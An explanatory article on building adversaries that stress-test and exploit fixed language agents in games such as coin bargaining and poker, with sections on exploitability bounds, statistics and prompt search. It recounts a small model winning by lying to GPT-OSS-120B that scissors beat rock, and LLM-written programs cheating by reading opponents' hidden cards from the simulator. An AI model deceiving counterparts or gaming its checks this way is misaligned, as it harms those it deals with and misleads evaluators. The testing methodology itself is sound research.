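# Automated adversaries against language agents in strategic games

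## What is an adversary against a language agent, and what would a perfect one do?

A language agent is a large language model set up to act on its own, together with its prompt, its memory, the tools it can call and the settings that control how it samples words. People now use such agents to haggle, bid in auctions and play cards, where the result depends on what somebody else does. An adversary is an opponent that a tester builds to do as well as possible against one language agent, called the target agent. The tester keeps the target agent fixed throughout, plays the adversary against it and records how much the adversary wins.

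Most of the theory comes from computer poker, where a player has a handful of legal actions at each turn. The same definitions apply to a language agent, but it also reads and writes free text, which makes the exact calculation infeasible.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange that contains all the parts of such a game. Two players divide ten coins. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their requests. The target agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, holds rock, and its opponent, a much smaller model, holds scissors.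 The opponent writes that scissors beat rock, so it values the coins more and the target should ask for less. The target complies.

A strategic game is any interaction like this one, in which each player's payoff (the points it ends up with) depends on every player's choices. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move or message in each situation a player can face. A situation includes only what the player has seen, so a policy cannot depend on the other side's hand until that side reveals it, truthfully or not.

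In the example, if the target asks for all ten coins and the opponent asks for none, the target earns 100 and the opponent 0. If both ask for ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 to the target and 5 to the opponent. If the lie works completely, the target earns 0 and the opponent 10. The totals are 100, 55 and 10, so this is a general-sum game, in which both players can gain or lose together. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. The distinction matters because the standard measure of how badly a player can lose is meant for zero-sum games, and most bargaining is not zero-sum.

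### What has to stay fixed

A target agent is fixed if it uses the same policy in every game. It may still respond to its opponent, or even learn the opponent's habits during a game, because a policy can react to anything that has happened so far in that game.

For a language agent, that rule depends on the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the sampling settings and the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that passes the state of the game to the model, runs its tools and turns its answer into a legal move. The sampling settings matter because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, which the temperature setting sharpens or flattens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same weights give a different policy than they do at temperature one.

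Small details of the prompt can determine which action a language model chooses. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six language models play versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the version with equal prizes for either match, Google's Gemma 4, reasoning before each answer and trying to match, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Swapping two lines of the prompt therefore switches the model from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. Averaged over both orders, it appears to choose between the actions at random with equal probability.

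The tester also has to account for memory between games. Foster began every decision in a fresh conversation. But if a target keeps notes from earlier games, the adversary faces a different policy in the second game, and the tester must either wipe the notes or treat the whole series as one long game.

Testers who reach a model through a company's servers control only part of this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting from any request that has reasoning switched on, and they cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, and the model determines when and how much to think. Developers can still set an effort level, which defaults to high on Claude Fable 5.2 but medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a tester who swaps one model for the other without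 setting it changes the effort level as well as the model. The model behind a name can also change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), "chat-latest" points to a snapshot that the company updates regularly, most recently on 24 November, so a target under that name could change halfway through a test.

### The best response

Once the target is fixed, its replies have fixed probabilities, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that finding the best policy against fixed players reduces to solving a form of Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a single agent acting in an uncertain environment.

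In the coin game, the state is everything the adversary has seen, which is its own hand and the messages so far. The action is its next message or its request for coins. The target's policy and the random draw determine the probability of each next state. The reward is the adversary's payoff. Only the adversary learns or changes, so any method for training a single agent applies.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, shows the saving in practice, though its target was a neural network rather than a language agent. Each opponent played a frozen copy of Solly, a network that had learned by playing itself. The paper explains that a compact network was enough for the opponent because its problem stayed fixed while it learned, whereas Solly's had not. The opponents earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early copy of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones.

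The perfect adversary against a fixed target is the best response, the policy a that maximises the expected payoff u(a, target), which is its average payoff over many games. It may do badly against other opponents. It never needs to randomise, because a target with a fixed policy does not adapt to patterns across games.

For small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the conventional method, which goes once through the tree of everything that can happen. At each possible ending, the program weights the payoff by the probability that chance and the target's policy lead there. Working backwards, it adds up these values wherever chance or the target moves, and takes the largest wherever the adversary moves. The value at the root is what a perfect adversary would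 earn.

### Exploitability

A perfect adversary's winnings do not by themselves measure a flaw in the target, because some seats at the table are better than others. The correction is to subtract what the adversary would have won anyway:

exploitability = max over a of u(a, target) − v

Here v is the value of the game to the adversary, which is its expected payoff when both sides play perfectly. In a two-player zero-sum game, this value is unique. If the target's exploitability is zero, even a perfect adversary's expected payoff is no higher than v.

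Foster's matching pennies provides a worked example of a language agent's exploitability. With the base prize at $10, the winner of each round gets 20 hypothetical dollars and the loser gets 10. The total is always $30, so subtracting $15 from each player's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the incentives. If both sides play perfectly, each gets $15 on average. Gemma 4 with a fixed prompt always chose the first-listed action, so an opponent who always mismatches that action gets $20 every round. Its exploitability is therefore $5 per round, the most this game allows. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, which makes their exploitability roughly $4.70 to $4.90 per round.

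In many games v is zero, which simplifies the formula. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric because both players have the same options and payoffs. If one could guarantee a profit, the other could too, but both cannot profit in a zero-sum game. Poker is not symmetric, because acting last is an advantage, but if the players swap seats after one game, each has the advantage once and the value of the pair of games is zero. Johanson and colleagues use this to measure exploitability without knowing the value of either seat, by averaging the best response's winnings over the two seats.

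Language games often offer no such way out. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that computing a game's value is in general as hard as computing perfect play. Alternating seats would get round that, but a language agent with instructions to sell a car has no buyer's prompt, and writing one produces another agent. In general-sum bargaining there may be no single value to subtract in the first place. Testers then compare against something else. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, report how much more their adversary earned than the same opponent had earned before they optimised it. That is a sensible number, but its size depends on how good the opponent was to begin with. (What an adversary should try to maximise in a general-sum game is a separate problem.)

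Published figures also follow two conventions, NashConv and exploitability, which differ by a factor of two in two-player games. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. Timbers and colleagues list a NashConv of 4.74 for a program that plays at random in Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards, so its exploitability is 2.37.

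Exploitability is a coarse measure in games that end in either a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an opponent needs before it finds the win.

### Why nobody can compute it for free text

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 9.17 × 10^17 game states. Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting each state once, at three billion per second, would take ten years. They avoided most of that work by reusing calculations across hands that look the same to an outside observer. This let them measure, for the first time, the worst-case performance of programs that play the full-size game.

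No shortcut of that kind is known for sentences. A realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^50, or 10^250, different messages of 50 tokens (about two sentences). A dialogue with five such messages from each side can run in 10^2,500 ways. Timbers and colleagues put Go at about 10^170 decision points and no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10^160, and they consider an exact best response intractable even in those games.

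Nearly all of those messages are gibberish, so the count overstates the size of the search. But even if only ten tokens make sense at each point, there are still 10^50 messages and 10^500 dialogues. At three billion messages a second, going through the opening message alone would take about 10^33 years. The tree walk also needs the exact probability of every reply the target might give to each message.

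One response is to shrink the game. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had players choose from a short menu of instructions to a language model instead of choosing their own words. In their fruit-trading game, a player picked one of four tones, such as "assertive" or "submissive", and the model wrote the message. Standard algorithms can handle a game of that size, but they only find a best response among tones, so they can't choose a specific lie, such as one about whether scissors beat rock. Gemp and colleagues also let the menu grow by sampling new instructions and keeping the one that scored best, but they concede that this can "never truly explore the infinite landscape of language".

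Exploits can be easy to find even in a space this large. The lie in the coin game, for example, takes one sentence. But the space is too large to check every alternative, so a tester who has found a good exploit cannot know by enumeration that no better one exists. The adversary's winnings are therefore only a lower bound on what a perfect adversary could win.

### Three ways to approximate it, and the access each needs

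Prompt and message search tries to find better instructions for the adversary's own model without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues used a program that wrote many variants of the instructions, played several games with each, and kept the variants that earned the most.

Reinforcement learning changes an attacker model's weights according to the payoffs the model earns against the target. Piche and colleagues used it to train their scissors player from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters.

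A language model can also write the adversary as a program, called a code strategy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game, the programming interface, and either the opposing players' source code or a summary of it. In most variants, the model also revised its program based on the scores.

How much the tester can see of the target limits the choice among them.

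| Access to the target | What the tester can do | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | Read past games and estimate the target's habits | Writing a code strategy from a description, untested |
| Unlimited play | Start new games at will and read the payoffs | Prompt search, training an attacker model, revising a code strategy |
| Log-probabilities | Read how likely each of the target's tokens was | Inferring what the target's moves reveal about its hidden information |
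| Weights | Run a private copy and control every setting | All of the above, with the target certain to stay fixed |

None of the three methods needs the target's weights, but Hennes and colleagues had something nearly as good, because their opponents were programs with readable source code. A language agent has no such code, so the tester must build a description of it from its games. "Unlimited" play is an idealisation too. Piche and colleagues also trained an attacker against GPT-5 nano, which they could reach only through OpenAI's servers, and constraints on that access limited them to a single training run.

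Log-probabilities are most useful to methods from the poker tradition. The search that Timbers and colleagues built uses the exact probabilities in the opponent's policy to infer which hidden cards the opponent probably holds. This approach mostly doesn't work against current language agents. OpenAI does not return log-probabilities when reasoning is on, and even if it did, they would not give the probability of a move, which is a sum over every train of reasoning that could have led to it. The tester has to estimate that probability by putting the target in the same situation many times and counting how often it makes each move. Foster collected 120 replies per decision from each commercial model, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way for a choice between two letters.

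## Why do an adversary's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability?

The definition of exploitability uses the best response, which nobody can compute for a game played in free text. A tester has to put the adversary at hand in its place, and the error from doing so always goes in the same direction. For any adversary a,

u(a, target) − v ≤ max over b of u(b, target) − v

The left side is the target's measured exploitability and the right side is its actual exploitability. The inequality holds because a is one of the policies b that the maximum ranges over, so no adversary can expect to win more than the best response. If an adversary wins 0.1 a game above the value of the game, the target's exploitability is at least 0.1, but it could be ten times as much.

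Both sides of the inequality are expected payoffs, but a tester observes only an average over a finite number of games. That average can be higher than the adversary's expected payoff, in which case the reported number may not be a lower bound on exploitability.

### Restriction gap and optimisation gap

Any method of building adversaries can produce only some policies, which make up its strategy class. In the fruit-trading game of Gemp and colleagues, for instance, the class contained four tones of voice and no specific lies. The shortfall between an adversary and the best response splits into two parts:

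restriction gap = winnings of the best response − winnings of the best policy in the strategy class

optimisation gap = winnings of the best policy in the strategy class − winnings of the adversary that the method found

Suppose an adversary plays rock-paper-scissors against a target and may send it a message before each round. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The value of the game is still zero, because either player can guarantee an average score of zero by ignoring the messages and choosing each move at random with equal probability, but the target in this example does not play that way.

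| Message from the adversary | Target plays rock | Target plays paper | Target plays scissors | Adversary's best move | Winnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Paper | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| "I will play rock" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Scissors | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 |

Suppose that no other message does better. The target's exploitability is then 0.85 a round.

Now suppose the tester's method can build only silent adversaries, and it stops early with one that plays rock and paper equally often. Silent rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and silent paper earns 0.3, so this adversary earns 0.1. Its optimisation gap is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and its restriction gap is 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.55.

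More training can close the optimisation gap, but it cannot touch the restriction gap. If the tester keeps going, the winnings rise to 0.3 and stay there. A flat training curve suggests that the method has found everything there is to find, yet a single sentence would nearly triple the target's losses. Rerunning the same method with a different random seed can expose part of an optimisation gap: if the second run reaches 0.25, the first was at least 0.15 short. To expose a restriction gap, the tester needs an adversary from outside the class. Neither experiment puts an upper limit on either gap. (Researchers have measured the full shortfall in games small enough to solve.)

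A wider strategy class can only shrink the restriction gap, but it may make the search harder. Timbers and colleagues give the example of local best response, a poker method that looks only a short way ahead and values positions with a hand-written rule. The version that could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in sometimes won less from poker programs than the version that could only fold or call. In those cases, the optimisation gap grew by more than the restriction gap shrank.

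### Adversaries that see too much

The inequality applies only to adversaries that play a legal policy, which can depend only on what the adversary is allowed to see. An adversary that saw the target's move before choosing its own would win 1 in every round of the example, more than the best response wins, so its winnings would not give a lower bound on exploitability.

The adversary is allowed to know the target's policy, since the best response is by definition fitted to it, but not the outcome of the target's private draws. In a negotiation, it can know how the target bargains at every possible reserve price (the worst price the target will accept), but not which reserve price the target has in the current one. Timbers and colleagues therefore built a search that inferred the opponent's hidden cards instead of starting from the true deal.

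Leaks of this kind are a practical problem when a language model writes the adversary. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write search programs for games, and lists reading the opponent's cards or dice directly from the simulator as a primary failure mode. Part of each program guesses the hidden state. Before a program may compete, an automatic check plays 20 trial games, requests ten guesses at almost every decision, and rejects the program if any guess contradicts what the player has seen. But a program that copied the true hidden cards would pass, because they never contradict what the player has seen. A stronger check would swap the hidden cards, leave everything visible unchanged, and see whether the guesses change. With a language agent, the simplest approach is to run the adversary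 in a separate process that receives only the messages and the adversary's own private information, and to check the logs for anything else that got through.

### The luckiest of fifty candidates

Even an adversary that plays legally can produce an estimate that is too high. Suppose a search produces 50 candidates, each with expected winnings of zero, and the tester plays 100 games with each. If a single game's payoff has a standard deviation of 1, each candidate's average has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. The tester reports only the highest average, and the largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore appears to win about 0.22 a game. If the target plays perfectly, its exploitability is zero, so 0.22 is not a valid lower bound.

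A confidence interval computed from the same games does not help. The one-sided 95% lower limit for a worthless candidate is above zero 5% of the time, so with 50 such candidates, the chance that at least one limit is above zero is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers candidates of differing quality. Let e be the standard error of each candidate's average, s the standard deviation of the candidates' true winnings, and κ the expected largest of K standard normal draws (1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16). On average, the winner's measured score is too high by

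e² / (s² + e²) × κ × √(s² + e²)

When s is zero, this reduces to κ × e, the 0.22 above. If the 50 candidates' true winnings have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise, the winner appears to earn 0.32 more than the average candidate, but half of that lead is luck.

The error can be large. Hu and Tang studied GEPA, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. A tester might improve an adversary's prompt the same way, although the task in this study was classifying questions rather than playing a game. When GEPA selected prompts on 16 questions, the gain by its own scores was 38.8 percentage points, but the gain on 600 questions it had never used was 19.2 points. In runs that started from a good prompt, the reported gain was 25.0 points and the real gain was 1.6. Hu and Tang used deterministic scoring, and they expect a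 larger winner's curse where results also vary from run to run, as they do in most games.

Playing more games with every candidate reduces the bias, but slowly. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove that when models are closely matched, the overstatement in the top leaderboard score shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. They compared 173 systems on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% was still 0.9 points too high. By the same rule, reducing the overstatement for 50 worthless adversaries from 0.22 to 0.01 would take about 50,000 games with each, or 2.5 million in all.

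### Fresh games and a one-sided limit

Choosing the best candidate with one set of games and measuring it with another takes far fewer resources. The tester picks a candidate by any method, freezes its weights, prompt, code and sampling settings, and then has it play new games. Its luck in the earlier games doesn't affect the new ones, so its average winnings in the new games are an unbiased estimate of its expected winnings.

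The average still has noise in it, so the tester reports a lower confidence limit rather than the average itself. With 1,000 fresh games and a standard deviation of 1:

standard error = 1 / √1,000 = 0.032

lower limit = average − 1.645 × 0.032 = average − 0.052

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, so if the frozen adversary averages 0.10, the tester can report with 95% confidence that it wins at least 0.048 a game. If the adversary was one of the 50 worthless candidates, its new average will probably be near zero and the lower limit near −0.05, which is not evidence of a flaw. The limit is one-sided because an upper limit on what this adversary wins would not be an upper limit on exploitability.

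Payoffs between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, a bound that Li and colleagues use to plan their experiments. In the example, the payoffs of the silent adversary that mixes rock and paper have a standard deviation of 0.77, which reduces the margin from 0.052 to 0.040.

The number of games a tester needs depends mainly on how small a flaw they want to detect. With a standard deviation of 1, these are the numbers that give a four-in-five chance that the 95% limit will lie above zero:

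| True winnings per game | Fresh games needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 70 |
| 0.1 | about 620 |
| 0.03 | about 6,900 |
| 0.01 | about 62,000 |

The tester should fix the number of games in advance, because someone who keeps playing until the lower confidence limit on average winnings rises above zero will eventually get that result even with an adversary that has no real advantage.

Li and colleagues follow a similar procedure with their game-playing programs. Before a champion becomes the next opponent to beat, it plays twice as many games as in an ordinary evaluation, all from random seeds not used during the search. It must win at least 60% of them and show an improvement at p < 0.01. The test consists of 1,000 games for fast games but only 26 for Crazyhouse, a slow variant of chess. Li and colleagues concede that with samples that small, the test mainly guards against programs that do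 not work at all.

Scoring prompts on fresh questions removes the bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang rescored their loops' starting and current prompts on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared, but a typical single estimate was still off by about 6 percentage points, as much as many of the gains under study.

The factor 1.645 is also unreliable for small samples, because it assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this assumption for fewer than a few hundred data points. Suppose an adversary wins 0.1 in 99% of games and loses 10 in the rest. Its expected winnings are slightly negative, but 37% of the time, a run of 100 games contains only wins. The tester then computes a standard deviation of zero and reports a lower limit of 0.1. When payoffs have known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is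 valid for any number n of independent games. For 95% confidence, this margin is the payoff range times √(ln 20 / 2n). With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 1,000 games, it is 0.077 instead of 0.052.

The fresh games must also be against the target itself, even if a tester with a limited budget could build an imitation of it from old transcripts. An adversary that does well against an imitation may be exploiting the imitation's mistakes, in which case a thousand new games against it will appear to confirm an exploit that does not work on the real target. Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied the equivalent shortcut in data-driven decision-making, where analysts choose a policy and then evaluate it on a model that they estimated from data. The reported gains were around 60% even when the true effect was zero, and splitting the sample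 did not solve the problem.

### Games that are not independent

Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of games gives the correct standard error only if the games are independent, and games between language agents often aren't. Many may use the same scenario or hand of cards, and rounds within one conversation share everything the players have already said. An adversary's lie that works in the first round may also work in later ones.

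*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard correction, which groups related observations into clusters and adds the covariances within each cluster to the variance of the average. If every cluster has m games and any two games in it have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 1,000 fresh games came from 50 conversations of 20 rounds each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each conversation. The multiplier is √4.8, or about 2.2, so the games carry as much information as about 210 independent ones. The margin rises from 0.052 to 0.114, and the lower limit for the adversary that averaged 0.10 falls below zero. The correction can be even larger in practice, since *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluations of language models, cites clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones.

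The safest design is to start each game in a new conversation with a newly drawn scenario. If the tester cares only about five particular scenarios, playing each equally often and averaging the results also works, because differences between the scenarios then add no uncertainty. If the five are meant to represent negotiation in general, the tester has only five clusters, and playing more games with the same scenarios can't make up for having so few of them.

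In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between language agents, all using GPT-4o-mini with prompts that contestants had written. Because the same pairs met more than once and every agent took part in many negotiations, the researchers clustered their standard errors by both pair and negotiator.

The paper's method for choosing a sample size can reintroduce the winner's curse. The paper took 200 recorded negotiations per agent, drew from these at random to simulate 1,000 competitions, and found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time. But every simulated competition draws on the same recorded negotiations, so a prompt that led in those by luck will also win most of the competitions. The result shows how many negotiations it takes to reproduce the recorded winner,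 which need not be the best prompt.

### A hosted target that changes

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how the model is delivered, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can change a hosted target's policy.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 models and compared the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability, and none in the 19 OpenAI models they tracked. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per model per year. At that rate, a given target has about a 3% chance of changing during a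 two-week test and about a 19% chance over three months. They counted only large and abrupt shifts, so smaller changes would add to this rate.

Testers cannot rule out from the documentation that a provider has changed its model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on its servers was the one in its safety evaluations. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a name that refers to one fixed snapshot. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing a random seed reduces variation within a snapshot, but does not stop the provider from replacing the snapshot.

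If the target changes after the tester has built the adversary but before the fresh games, the result is still a valid lower bound for the new target, though probably a looser one, because the adversary was fitted to the old target. If the target changes during the fresh games, the average mixes results from two versions, and the tester can conclude only that at least one of them is that exploitable. It therefore makes sense to play the fresh games within a short period and record the dates.

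The method of Chauvin and colleagues costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it needs log-probabilities, which reasoning models often do not return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test for a user with only black-box access to the model. A tester can also put the target in a few fixed game situations before and after the fresh games and compare its moves, but this is less sensitive. The tester needs nearly 400 replies each time to have an 80% chance of noticing that the target now plays rock 60% of the time instead of 50%.

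### An unknown game value

So far the value v has been zero, so winnings have equaled measured exploitability. If v is unknown, an adversary that wins 0.10 a game may have found no flaw, because a perfect player in its seat might average 0.15 even against a perfect opponent.

If the tester can show that v is at most w, then the winnings minus w are a valid, though looser, lower bound on exploitability. Any error in estimating v must be on the high side, because an estimate that is too low can make the target look more exploitable than it is.

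Wang and colleagues reported an adversary's improvement over an ordinary opponent in bargaining. In a zero-sum game, such an improvement cannot replace the lower bound on exploitability. Suppose v is zero, the ordinary opponent loses 0.3 a game to the target, and the optimised adversary breaks even. The improvement is 0.3, but it is no evidence that the target is exploitable.

When the target can play both seats of a two-player zero-sum game, the values of the two seats cancel, and the adversary's total winnings from both seats are a lower bound on NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. The tester has to build and test an adversary for each seat, since the best policy in one may be poor in the other. *Beyond Reasoning* trained a separate opponent against a neural network for each seat at its three-player Liar's Poker table. Reporting only the seat with the highest winnings would count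 that seat's natural advantage as a flaw in the target and favour the seat where the adversary was lucky.

### Combining several adversaries

Each adversary gives a lower bound on the same agent's exploitability, so a tester with several adversaries should report the largest bound. Averaging the bounds would give a looser one, and adding them would be wrong because a single adversary usually cannot win the combined amount.

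Again, the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies large populations of simulated agents rather than language agents, trained three best responses by different methods from different starting points. It based its lower bound on the largest payoff, averaging over 1,000 episodes. If a tester uses the same episodes to pick the largest payoff and to estimate it, the estimate for three equally good adversaries will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The same bias arises when a tester trains one attacker model from five random seeds and reports the best run. The tester can keep the best run, since the bound concerns the strongest adversary anybody has found, but its score has to come from fresh games.

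A tester who already has a clear favourite should use all the fresh games on it. A tester without one can play fresh games with every finalist and make each limit stricter. The simplest way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of finalists. With three finalists, each limit must hold with 98.3% confidence, which raises the factor from 1.645 to 2.13 and the margin for 1,000 games from 0.052 to 0.067.

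Suppose that in the rock-paper-scissors example, a code strategy averages 0.12 over its 1,000 games, a searched prompt averages 0.30 and a trained attacker model averages 0.81, with a standard deviation of 1. Their lower limits are 0.05, 0.23 and 0.74. The tester reports 0.74 and can be 95% confident that all three limits hold. The correction is valid even if the results are correlated, but it reduces precision. If the attacker model alone had been tested, over 3,000 games, its margin would have been 0.03 instead of 0.07. The tester must also count finalists that failed. If the tester freezes one adversary, gets a limit below zero and then tries another, the count is two.

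*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for prompts found by automatic search. The analyst freezes a shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. A resampling method then gives confidence bands that hold at once for all the systems and search budgets compared. The bands describe a rule that picks a candidate at random according to the weights, so for adversaries they would bound the winnings of a mixture. A mixture of adversaries is itself an adversary, so the bound is valid, but the mixture can never win more than its best member.

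A combination that switches between adversaries can earn more than any of them alone. Suppose one adversary earns 0.4 with a strong hand and −0.2 with a weak one, while another earns nothing with a strong hand and 0.1 with a weak one. If both hands are equally likely, the adversaries average 0.10 and 0.05. A program that uses the better adversary for each hand averages 0.25. This policy is legal because it depends only on the program's own hand, which it is allowed to see. But the tester chose the switching rule by looking at past results, so the combination counts as a new adversary and must be tested on new games.

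## How can prompts and messages be searched for a way to beat the agent?

Prompt search and message search both use an ordinary language model as the adversary. In prompt search, the tester searches over the instructions this model receives, and in message search, over the messages it sends.

In prompt search, the tester tries out strategies written as instructions to the adversary's model. Against an agent that sells cars, the tester might try "open very low and concede slowly", run some negotiations, look at the prices and then try another instruction. The instruction stays the same for the whole game, and the model chooses what to write at each turn. In message search, the adversary drafts several messages at each turn, simulates the target's reply to each, and sends the draft with the best simulated outcome.

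Almost all the computation in prompt search happens before the test, so the finished adversary takes no more compute to run than any other language agent. Message search has to be repeated at every turn of every game.

### Instructions as moves in a game

Gemp and colleagues gave prompt search its game-theoretic form. Their players choose instructions for a language model from a short menu, and each choice is a move in the game tree. The wording of the message that follows varies at random, so it counts as a chance event, like a deal of cards. When the dialogue ends, another language model reads it and works out the payoffs.

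Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm that solves these games, comes from computer poker. At each decision, it records how much each alternative would have gained and gradually shifts towards those that would have done better. Gemp and colleagues ran it on 200 generated games in each of three domains. When both players were ordinary agents with no particular instruction, a player who switched to the solver's instructions gained 0.106 in debates (which a judge scores 0 or 1), 0.038 in fruit trading and 0.037 in scheduling meetings. When both players followed the solver, the NashConv was only 0.024, 0.009 and 0.010.

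The gains from switching come close to measuring how much an adversary can gain against the ordinary agent, which is what a tester wants to know. A best response would gain at least as much, and probably more, because the solver looked for instructions that hold up against a strategic opponent instead of the ones that earn the most against this fixed agent. The low NashConv figures are weaker evidence. They show that a player who follows the solver loses little to opponents who choose from the same short list, which leaves out nearly everything an opponent could write.

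The payoffs in these games are also estimates, produced by a scoring model that Gemp and colleagues checked on dialogues with known outcomes. The average error was 6% of the possible range in fruit trading and 7% in scheduling with the larger of two versions of Google's PaLM 2, and 55% and 29% with the smaller. In one dialogue that ended without an agreement, the model reported a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries. Such errors are a particular danger for an adversary, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring messages will also keep those that score well by mistake. Where the rules allow it, ordinary software should calculate the payoff from the final deal.

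### The prompt-search loop

Against a fixed target, the tester doesn't have to solve the whole game. It is enough to repeat these steps:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes several candidate instructions for the adversary.
2. The adversary plays a number of games against the target with each instruction.
3. The tester averages the payoffs for each instruction.
4. The proposer reads the scores, and usually the transcripts, and writes revised instructions.
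5. The tester keeps the best instructions and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The winner then plays fresh games, because the score that got it selected is probably too high.

Gemp and colleagues describe several versions that use only the scores. The simplest, called "shotgun", keeps the best of a fixed number of new instructions. Another stops at the first instruction that beats the current one. A third shows the proposer all earlier instructions in order from worst to best and asks it to continue the list. In the fruit-trading game, the list began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and three rounds of search added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

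Most of the methods for searching prompts came from work on single-agent tasks. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) traces them to APE (2022), which showed that a program could optimise prompts automatically when given a performance measure. ProTeGi (2023) had the model analyse failures and edit the prompt to correct them, and OPRO (2023) gave the model a history of prompts and their scores. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) credits a separate 2023 paper with the idea of using a language model to make the mutations in an evolutionary algorithm, which was first applied to writing programs.

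*MEMO* (2026) applies prompt-optimization methods to two-player zero-sum language games. In TextGrad, one of its baselines, a language model reads game transcripts and lists weaknesses in the system prompt that may have led to losses. The model is told not to propose a rewrite at that stage. MIPRO, another baseline, uses the current system prompt and information about the game to propose new prompts, and can append worked examples to them.

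Fernandes and colleagues built a careful version of this search. Their agents moved around a grid world with no opponent, but the same procedure can be used against a fixed opponent, which the agent can treat as part of its environment. In each cycle, the agent plays 20 episodes with new random seeds. One language model reads a sample of them and lists problems in order of severity, together with the part of the agent responsible for each. Another rewrites the prompt to fix the first problem. The revised agent replays the 20 seeds, and if its average improves by more than a set threshold, it must pass the same test on 20 held-out seeds. If the revision fails either test, the program tries the next problem on the list.

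Revising the prompts raised the average success rate over five tasks from 65.5% to 79.2% in the best configuration, even though the original prompts already contained advice about the tasks. On the hardest task, the benchmark's standard agent never succeeded, while the optimised agent succeeded 72.5% of the time, although some of that difference comes from splitting the agent into two parts. If each cycle tests one revision and that revision reaches the second stage, 20 cycles take about 1,200 episodes.

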